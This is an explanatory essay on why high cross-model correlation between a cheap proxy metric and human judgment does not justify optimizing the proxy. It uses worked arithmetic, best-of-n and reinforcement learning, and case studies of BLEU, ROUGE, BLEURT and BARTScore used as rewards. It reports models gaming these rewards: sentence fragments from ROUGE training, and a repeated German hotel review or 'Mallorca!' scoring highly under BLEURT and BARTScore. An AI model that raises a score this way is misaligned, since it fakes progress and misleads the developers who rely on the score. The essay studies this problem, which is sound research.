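# Why correlation with a trusted metric does not license optimizing a cheap proxy

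## What a correlation across models shows, and what optimization asks of it

A proxy metric is a cheap score that developers use in place of a trusted metric, which is richer but slow or expensive to obtain. In machine translation, the trusted metric is usually a rating by expert translators, and the proxy is a formula or neural network that scores a translation almost instantly. For chatbots, the trusted metric is usually the preference of a large number of people, and the proxy is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. People disagree and make mistakes, so "trusted" only means trusted more than the proxy.

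Developers typically justify a proxy by scoring a set of existing models on both metrics and reporting how closely the scores agree. This is the cross-model correlation, with one data point per model. For *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with long-term memory, the developers collected 150 ratings from six annotators on eight models, converted them into a human ranking, and found that the models people preferred also had lower automated failure rates. They drew the modest conclusion that the automated metric can serve as a ranking proxy for human judgment. Other developers go further and use such proxies to build models. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that two popular benchmarks with LLM judges have been used this way, as well as for evaluation, because they reach rank correlations of about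 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers.

In translation, too, metrics once used to choose between finished models now filter training data, pick which candidate translation to output, and stand in for human preferences during training, as *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes. These are all ways of optimizing a proxy, and sometimes they work. *AutoMetrics* (2025) generated metrics from about 80 human-labelled examples, checked their correlation with human ratings, and then optimized against them in a case study on Tau-Bench, a test of AI agents. The gains matched or exceeded those from optimizing a reward that a program could verify. But a cross-model correlation, however high, is weak evidence about whether optimizing a proxy will help.

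### The coefficients and the points behind them

Three coefficients are in common use, and all of them run from −1 to 1.

- Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it measures only whether the two metrics put things in the same order.
- Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs that both metrics order the same way with the number they order oppositely, with a correction for ties.

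The choice of correlation coefficient can matter because rank coefficients heavily penalize a metric for swapping two systems of nearly equal quality. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason the main translation-metrics competition has used Pearson's r for system-level comparisons since 2014.

A correlation depends on which points go into the calculation. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish a system-level correlation, which compares systems' average scores over all inputs, from a within-model correlation, which compares scores over the individual outputs of one system at a time. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, they estimated 0.92 across systems and 0.35 within one, averaged over evaluation sets for summarization, translation, dialogue and other tasks. The within-model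 figure covers outputs for different inputs, so it doesn't quite measure agreement over several answers to the same question, which is what matters when a developer has to pick an answer.

Researchers knew about the gap between system-level and answer-level correlation well before LLM judges. Earlier work had found high system-level correlations for automatic metrics, but *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.31 between human ratings of individual answers and ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference text. An edit could raise a low-scoring answer's ROUGE score without making the answer better to a human reader.

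### Ranking, choosing and training

A developer can use a proxy to rank existing models, to choose among one model's outputs, or to train on the score.

Ranking models relies on averages over many prompts, so a proxy can misjudge many individual answers and still order the models correctly. A cross-model correlation directly tests how well the proxy ranks models, at least for models similar to those tested.

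Choosing among outputs usually means best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Because every candidate comes from the same model and answers the same prompt, a proxy's ability to distinguish strong models from weak ones, or easy prompts from hard ones, doesn't help here. The proxy has to distinguish between answers that may be very similar.

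Training on the score usually means reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a distribution over outputs. The proxy scores some of the policy's outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The cycle then repeats with outputs from the updated policy. The proxy is often a reward model, which is trained on human or machine preferences to score outputs. Filtering training data by the score, or adjusting a system's design until the score rises, has a similar effect.

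Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as probable as before, so its KL divergence cannot exceed ln n, about 2.8 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives sharper upper bounds. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

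### One proxy with two correlations

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of quality, which the trusted metric measures, and style, which is anything else that raises the score, such as length or a confident tone. Assume both are normally distributed and, for now, independent.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies proxies that equal the goal plus an independent discrepancy. The correlation between such a proxy and the goal is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal. This ratio depends on the set of things being compared, so the same proxy can have very different correlations with the goal in different sets.

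Compare models first. Some are much better than others, so let quality have a standard deviation of 10 across models and style only 2.

- Variance of the proxy: 10² + 2² = 104, a standard deviation of about 10.2.
- Covariance of the proxy with quality: 10² = 100.
- Correlation: 100 / (10.2 × 10) = 0.98.

Many answers by one model to one prompt are all about equally good but differ a lot in style, so we assume a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 3 for style.

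- Variance of the proxy: 1² + 3² = 10, a standard deviation of about 3.16.
- Covariance of the proxy with quality: 1² = 1.
- Correlation: 1 / (3.16 × 1) = 0.32.

A developer who has seen only the 0.98 correlation now runs best-of-16. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the proxy score rises by 1.77 × 3.16, or about 5.6. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates a standard result for normal variables, which gives the expected gain in quality as the correlation times the standard deviation of quality times the expected maximum. Here that is 0.316 × 1 × 1.77, or about 0.56. The other 5.0 points of the rise are style. A perfect selector would have gained 1.77 points of quality, so the proxy achieved about a third of the possible gain.

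This is disappointing but harmless. It becomes harmful if style trades off against quality, for instance because padding an answer makes it less accurate. Suppose style and quality correlate at −0.5 within the model.

- Covariance of quality with style: −0.5 × 1 × 3 = −1.5.
- Variance of the proxy: 1 + 9 + 2 × (−1.5) = 7, a standard deviation of about 2.65.
- Rise in the proxy under best-of-16: 1.77 × 2.65, or about 4.7.
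- Covariance of the proxy with quality: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.
- Correlation: −0.5 / (2.65 × 1) = −0.19.
- Change in quality: −0.189 × 1 × 1.77, or about −0.33.

The proxy score rises by nearly five points, but the answers get worse. The cross-model correlation is still 0.98 because the numbers used to calculate it haven't changed.

Even the 0.98 depends on having a wide range of models. If quality had a standard deviation of 2 across the models instead of 10, the same proxy's correlation would drop to 2/√8, or 0.71. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that leading translation metrics correlated with human judgment at up to 0.9 over a large group of systems, but markedly less over the best few. Gao, Liu and colleagues found a similarly sharp decline when chat benchmarks ranked models of similar strength. Successive versions of a developer's own model are usually similar in strength too.

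### How much a real judge captures

The numbers above are invented, but Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same kind of gap with a real judge. The test used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each, from variants of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Over all the answers together, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation was 0.27. Picking the judge's favourite captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. (In the normal model above, this share equals the within-model correlation, so 21% is roughly what one should expect.)

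Most of the agreement between the judge and the reference came from differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Knowing that a prompt tends to draw poor answers does not help pick the best of four answers to it. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at separating the good answers from each other.

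The 0.47 is a correlation across individual answers, not across models, and the variation that dominates it comes from prompts, but the same arithmetic applies. Some of the loss came from the scoring format, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied two-thirds of the pairs. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61% in a best-of-2 test, but the advantage disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test.

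The candidates in the main test came from more than one policy, whereas ordinary best-of-n samples from one. Landesberg also ran a pilot of that ordinary kind, with four samples per prompt from a single Llama model, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the stronger GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was higher than in the main test, at 0.70, but selection did worse, capturing 2.2% of the possible gain. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29. With only 24 prompts, the 2.2% could easily be off by a lot.

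### Models that nobody had tuned to the proxy

So far we have only used the proxy to choose among outputs of a fixed model. Training a model against the proxy raises a deeper problem, because the correlation was measured across models that nobody had tuned to the proxy and may not hold for one that has been.

Pombal and colleagues put this in notation. Normally a translation metric computes a score from a source text, a model's output and a reference translation. Once the metric has been used to select the output, or has shaped the model's weights through its training data, the output is itself a function of the metric. The tuned model then no longer belongs to the population that produced the correlation. Existing models differ in quality for many reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as their size or training data. A model optimized on the proxy differs from its predecessor in whatever way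 raised the score, which in the example above was mostly style.

This is usually called Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong as a prediction, since proxies sometimes remain good measures after becoming targets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, gives a more usable version, which is that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide. Online platforms can do something close to this by checking whether past changes in a proxy tracked changes in the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues did so with 307 A/B tests in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023).

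It would be natural to conclude that developers should just report the within-model correlation instead. For best-of-n with a small n that would be a big improvement. For training it is not enough, and a toy case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes it easy to see why. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with a spurious feature that C happens to have in abundance, and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the original policy the proxy and quality correlate at 0.88, because C is too rare to affect the figure much. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives:

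| n | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first the proxy helps, because it correctly scores A above B. Quality peaks at n = 4. Beyond that, C appears among the samples more often, and the proxy selects it whenever it appears. In this stage, called overoptimization, the proxy score keeps rising while the trusted score falls. Reinforcement learning on the same score, with no KL penalty, would push towards a policy that always answers C. That policy would have a proxy score of 0.64, a quality of 0.4 and a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. A developer who stopped at n = 4 would see a real improvement, but could not tell from the 0.88 correlation that quality would be far worse at n = 100.

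## BLEU and ROUGE as training rewards

For many years BLEU was the standard proxy metric for translation, and ROUGE for summarization. Both count the words and phrases that a model's output shares with a reference, which is a translation or summary written by a person. Developers were tuning translation systems on BLEU by 2003, and in the mid-2010s researchers began to use both metrics as rewards for neural networks. In three of those experiments, from 2016, 2017 and 2020, people also judged the results. The models are obsolete, but the experiments are still some of the easiest to follow, because anyone can work out by hand what the reward counts.

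### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU is built on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives four shares, p₁ to p₄, and the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

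ROUGE is a family of scores. Lin's *ROUGE* defines ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Lin's example compares two outputs with the reference "police killed the gunman". The table adds a third output, a fair paraphrase, and uses BLEU only up to n = 2 because the sentences are so short.

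| Output | Shared words | Shared bigrams | BLEU (n ≤ 2) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| officers shot the attacker | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

BLEU gives the same score to the first two outputs, although one reverses who killed whom. The paraphrase scores lowest on both metrics.

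Longer sentences leave much more room for this. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006), point out that a translation can be cut wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't appear in the reference, and the pieces shuffled without losing any matches. An 18-token translation with 10 matching bigrams has (18 − 10)!, or 40,320, such orderings. For some sentences from a leading 2005 system, the number exceeded 10⁷³. Optimizing the score doesn't particularly favour a scrambled ordering over a fluent one with the same score, but it doesn't keep the output fluent either if breaking up a sentence makes it easier to fit in another match.

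### The correlations that justified them

Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. They reported correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with two groups of human judges, one of English speakers and one of Chinese speakers who also knew English. Each correlation was computed from five data points, two of which were human translators. Because the translations ranged so widely in quality, the correlations are weak evidence that BLEU can tell two similar machines apart.

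Callison-Burch and colleagues found two cases where BLEU disagreed sharply with human judges. In the first, an official 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English entries, the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Its developers had asked English speakers to choose among machine translations of each phrase and edit the result, so its wording differed from that of the other entries. The R² (the square of Pearson's r) between BLEU and adequacy, a rating of how much of the meaning survives, was 0.14 with this entry and 0.87 without it. For fluency, R² was 0.002 with the entry and 0.74 without it.

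The second case compared Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems that learned from example translations. One of the statistical systems was deliberately trained on only 1/64 of the available text, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences and found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied. The paper concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing systems that work in similar ways.

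An unusual system can also make a metric look much better than it is. *Tangled up in BLEU* looks at 22 English-to-German systems from a 2019 competition. BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.97 across all 22, but at only 0.81 without two outlying systems. With a different implementation of BLEU, removing the same two systems cut the correlation from 0.92 to 0.42. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so practically all of it came from those two systems. When the researchers drew random sets of ten systems, every metric they tested correlated above 0.97 whenever the set included the worst outlier, because almost any metric can separate a terrible translation system from the rest.

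Outliers don't always inflate a metric's correlation. Among Gujarati-to-English systems, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had misjudged that system. The researchers also warn against reading too much into low correlations among the few best systems. Correlations are unstable in any small group of systems of similar quality, including mediocre ones, so the data can't establish whether metrics get worse as translation improves.

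A developer deciding whether to keep a change learns more from differences between pairs of systems. Across 1,362 pairs, human raters could confirm an improvement for only about half of the BLEU gains of one or two points, the size most papers reported. Even among pairs three to five points apart, about a quarter were of similar quality.

ROUGE's validation had a different limitation, which was that it didn't test readability. Lin used data from a series of summarization competitions, with 6 to 18 systems per task. Human judges had scored how much of one human-written summary's content each system's summary covered. Coverage is reasonable to measure, but a metric can correlate perfectly with it while ignoring whether the sentences are grammatical.

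### Google's translator and its raters

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) describes the neural network Google built to improve on its older phrase-based translator. Wu and colleagues first trained the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to give high probability to each word of the reference translation, and then refined it by reinforcement learning.

BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a similar metric called GLEU. It pools all n-grams of up to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two. In the gunman example, each of the first two outputs contains ten such n-grams, four of which match, so GLEU would be 0.4 for both. To stabilize training, the team added the likelihood objective to the reward with a small weight, and stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved.

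For English to French, refinement raised BLEU on the test set from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, so the gain didn't carry over to new sentences even on the same metric.

For the human evaluation of English-to-French translation, the team combined eight models into an ensemble. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

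| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 points of human rating, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02.

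This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning didn't help, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the translations worse. Wu and colleagues note that 500 examples is a small sample, that raters may not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU, and that BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. They still had enough doubt to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data. A later review, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), adds that researchers struggled to get any gains from reinforcement learning once the baseline models were stronger.

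### Summaries trained on ROUGE alone

Summarization gave a much clearer result. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of one model on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The first learned by maximum likelihood. The second started from the first and then trained only on ROUGE-L as a reward. For each article, it produced one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower. The third trained on a mixture of the two objectives.

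The researchers then picked 100 test articles at random. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

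Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. A sample summary of a Formula One report shows how this can happen. After two good sentences, it breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The reference contains the words "Lewis Hamilton has" at the start of a longer sentence, so the fragment counts as three matching words and a matching trigram, and nothing in the reward requires the model to finish the sentence. The summary ends with stray words, including "In" and "And", which also occur in the reference. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the maximum-likelihood model's summary of the same article.

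One would expect readability to suffer, since Lin's judges had scored only coverage. But relevance fell too, even though it is close to what ROUGE had been validated on. Relevance scores may have dropped partly because people struggle to find the content in broken sentences.

The defect depended on which ROUGE variant was used as the reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

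ROUGE scores and human ratings agreed on how the maximum-likelihood and mixed models compared. They disagreed only about the model trained on ROUGE alone. Paulus and colleagues noticed this and warned that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE can harm the quality of a model's output. They were less careful in their abstract, which gives the ROUGE-only model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then mentions that human evaluation found higher-quality summaries, although that finding was about the mixed model.

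### ROUGE compared with a learned reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether any failure of ROUGE as a reward would also occur with other proxies under the same optimization pressure. They compared ROUGE with several reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each proxy, they used best-of-n to select summaries sampled from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, with n up to 2,048, and measured how often hired labelers preferred the selected summary to the reference. A best-of-2,048 policy has a KL divergence of up to 6.6 from the original model, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16, so this is a much harder test than developers' usual practice.

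Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving their quality sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and quality peaked at a substantially lower level. Policies trained hard enough against an early reward model also got worse. With moderate optimization, though, the learned reward worked very well. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it with reinforcement learning wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

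Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each metric agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries from the same model was better. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Agreement with labelers on pairs from | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary | Reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained by imitation | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
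| The same size, trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the first model, ROUGE did no better than a rule of always choosing the longer summary. On the second, it did no better than chance. Some of this decline must come from harder comparisons, because the labelers also agreed less with each other, but the length rule and the reward model stayed above chance.

Training the second model on a reward other than ROUGE was enough to make ROUGE useless for choosing among its summaries. A developer who relied on ROUGE to compare models would also have rejected the ones people preferred, because on the Reddit posts, the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ones trained by imitation.

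Another problem with rewarding similarity to a reference is that the reference may not be very good, yet an exact copy of it gets the highest possible score. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Paulus and colleagues had used, Stiennon's labelers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of the difference was due to length, and adjusting for it lowered the second score to 5.68. Still, when the researchers examined 20 cases where a labeler had strongly preferred the opening sentences, they found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that optimized ROUGE perfectly would learn to reproduce these faults.

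### When word overlap did little harm

A defender of the two metrics could reply that developers seldom trained on them alone, and that more careful training gave fine results. There is good evidence for this. In the 2017 experiment, the mixed objective received the best human ratings of the three and better ROUGE scores than maximum likelihood. Its human ratings were about 0.3 points higher than maximum likelihood's on each scale, which might be noise with only 100 articles, but they show no sign of damage. Google's mixed objective left human ratings practically unchanged.

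Mixing in the likelihood objective helps because it rewards the model for giving high probability to complete sentences that people wrote, so a model that has drifted into fragments does badly on it. The effect resembles that of a KL penalty.

Older statistical translators had even less opportunity to exploit BLEU, because tuning adjusted only the weights on a few component scores, such as how probable a phrase's translation was. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but listed this tuning among its appropriate uses until a better metric came along. In their own data, most of the six fully automatic entries in the 2005 evaluation had tuned their weights on BLEU, and BLEU's R² with adequacy across the six was 0.87. Six systems is very few, but the result supports their view and shows that a correlation can survive when most of the systems have been lightly tuned to the metric.

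I accept most of this reply, but I think "little harm" is a low standard. Google's refinement took about three extra days of training for English to French and produced no improvement that raters could see. Human ratings were also needed to discover that the mixed summarizer was better, since ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were both higher for the model that wrote in fragments.

By 2026, other metrics had largely replaced both BLEU and ROUGE in evaluation. In 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU* urged researchers to switch to chrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words, or to the neural metrics YiSi-1 and ESIM. Translation researchers now rely mainly on neural metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET, while researchers evaluating summaries and chat answers mostly use LLM judges.

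Some recent work has nevertheless returned to word overlap as a reward. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers about as often as strong reward models did, and that reinforcement learning on BLEU was surprisingly effective for teaching models to follow instructions. BLEU matched the reward models most closely on writing and code, but did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

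*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares five overlap metrics (BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE) as rewards for a model that answers questions about spoken audio. Training on any one of them gave the best result on that metric, usually at the expense of the others. The researchers chose BLEU because training on it gave the best average.

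## Training a translation model on learned metrics

If word overlap makes a poor reward, one remedy is to train on a metric that agrees better with human judgments. From 2020 onwards, translation researchers had several such neural metrics, including BLEURT, COMET and BARTScore. These metrics compare sentences by meaning, so a good paraphrase can score well. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on them in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, and some of the models stopped translating, though others seemed fine.

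### How the metrics compute a score

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) builds a metric from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. BERT processes the reference and the candidate translation together, and a final layer converts the resulting vector into a single number. The researchers trained the network to predict human ratings. Because ratings are scarce, they first trained it to predict other targets, including BLEU and ROUGE scores, on 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs made by altering sentences from Wikipedia.

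COMET also uses the source sentence. In the design that *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa converts the source, candidate and reference into separate vectors. COMET multiplies the candidate's vector by each of the other two, element by element, and also takes the differences. A small network, again trained to predict human judgments, turns the results into a score.

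BARTScore needs no human ratings. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, used BART, a language model that reads one text and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of another. The score is the average log probability:

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the text that BART reads and y is the m-token text whose probability it calculates. The score is a kind of precision when x is the reference and y is the translation. Swapping them gives a kind of recall, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the two scores for translation.

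BARTScore, BLEURT and COMET all agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. Yuan and colleagues compared the metrics on pairs of translations of the same sentence, from seven languages into English. Kendall's τ with human judgments was 0.206 for BLEU, 0.317 for the version of BARTScore that Yan and colleagues later used for translation into English, 0.325 for BLEURT and 0.339 for COMET. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) tested how well metrics rank whole systems. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with human ratings on which system was better 83.4% of the time, BLEURT 80.0% and BLEU 74.6%. The paper recommended COMET as the main metric and advised against using BLEU at all.

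It was reasonable to hope that better evaluation metrics would make better rewards. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, argued that BLEU gives a model no guidance about phrases that don't match the reference, whereas a metric trained on human ratings might balance accuracy, fluency and completeness as people do. The τ figures were also better evidence than a cross-model correlation alone, because they come from comparing translations of the same sentence. But none of the systems that produced those translations had been tuned on BLEURT, COMET or BARTScore.

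### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training makes the reference translation more probable. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, instead had the model generate several candidates and shifted probability towards those with the best scores. The aim is to minimize the risk, or expected loss:

R(θ) = Σ P(y | x; θ) × Δ(y, y*)

In this formula x is a source sentence, y* is its reference, y is a possible translation and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss Δ is usually the metric's score with a minus sign. The sum covers every training sentence and every possible translation of it, which is far too many to calculate. In practice, researchers use a small set of candidates for each sentence and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1:

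Q(y | x) = P(y | x; θ)^α / Σ P(y′ | x; θ)^α

The sum here covers only the candidates in the set, and a larger α puts more of the weight on the most probable ones.

Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates.

| Candidate | Loss | Probability in a poor model | Probability in a good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss | | −0.50 | −0.83 |

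Each training step pushes a candidate's log probability up or down in proportion to α × Q × (expected loss − its own loss). In the poor model, with α = 1, the push is 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for A and 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 for B. It is zero for C, whose loss equals the expected loss. The calculation needs only the metric's scores, so it works with any metric, including a large neural network. It also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. If a bad translation gets a high score and the model produces it often enough to appear among the candidates, training will make it more common.

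### The hotel review

Yan and colleagues trained a standard Transformer, the usual neural network for translation, in six directions, from English into German, Chinese and Finnish and back. After ordinary training, they tuned a copy of each model on each metric by minimum risk training, with 12 candidate translations per sentence. They kept the version that scored highest on the metric used as the reward.

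Besides BLEU and the three metrics above, they tested BERTScore, which matches the word vectors of two texts, and UniTE, another network trained on human ratings. This table gives the English-to-German results as percentage changes from the score after ordinary training. UniTE has two forms, and the table uses the one that takes only the translation and the reference as input.

| Tuned on | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
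|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | −0.2% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | −3% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |

A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. BLEU can't fall by more than 100% because it can't go below zero. The zero point of a score like COMET's is arbitrary, so a fall of 435% isn't four times as bad as BLEU's fall of 100%.

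Yan and colleagues found that the BLEURT-tuned model produced the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The review praises the hotel's location twice and describes the staff with the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". The model produced a nearly identical review for another 386 sentences, so the two made up 36% of the output. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The researchers call such a text a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference.

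Early in the tuning, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all rose, while BLEU and BERTScore fell. A developer who tracked only BLEURT would have seen a 15% improvement and kept the model that wrote hotel reviews, but one who also tracked COMET could have stopped before the collapse.

Tuning on BARTScore did even more widespread damage, cutting BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions, all except Finnish to English. The most common output from German to English was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

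### Why English escaped

BLEURT caused no such collapse when the model translated into English. The next table shows the changes and the number of tuning steps before BLEURT peaked.

| Direction | Steps | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
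| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |

The more steps BLEURT took to peak, the more BLEU fell. This is probably because the model found a flaw that let BLEURT keep rising in German and Chinese but not in English. It doesn't mean that English would have collapsed too with more tuning, because BLEURT had already stopped rising there. The models that translate into English had also changed less, so they are a weaker test of BLEURT than they seem.

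Shu and colleagues raised BLEURT scores further for translations into English, by 11% to 80% across four source languages, using an earlier version of the metric and a different training method. For three of the languages, crowdworkers compared the tuned models' translations with the original models'. They preferred the tuned models on coverage (whether any meaning is missing) for 23% of sentences and the originals for 17%. On adequacy the split was 24% to 22%, and on fluency the two tied. Shu and colleagues call the coverage result a clear sign of improvement, which is too strong because the lead is only about nine sentences out of at most 150. But the quality of the translations clearly hadn't collapsed, even from Japanese, where BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

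Tuning on COMET lowered BLEU by 3% to 15% across all six translation directions, while UniTE scores rose. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to express the right meaning in words that differ from the reference. The rise in UniTE is weak evidence for this, because UniTE and COMET both use XLM-RoBERTa, and the researchers found that metrics with the same underlying model tend to move together. They also acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share. They collected no human ratings. Such ratings are hardly needed to judge the repeated hotel review, but without them it remains unclear whether the COMET-tuned translations were better.
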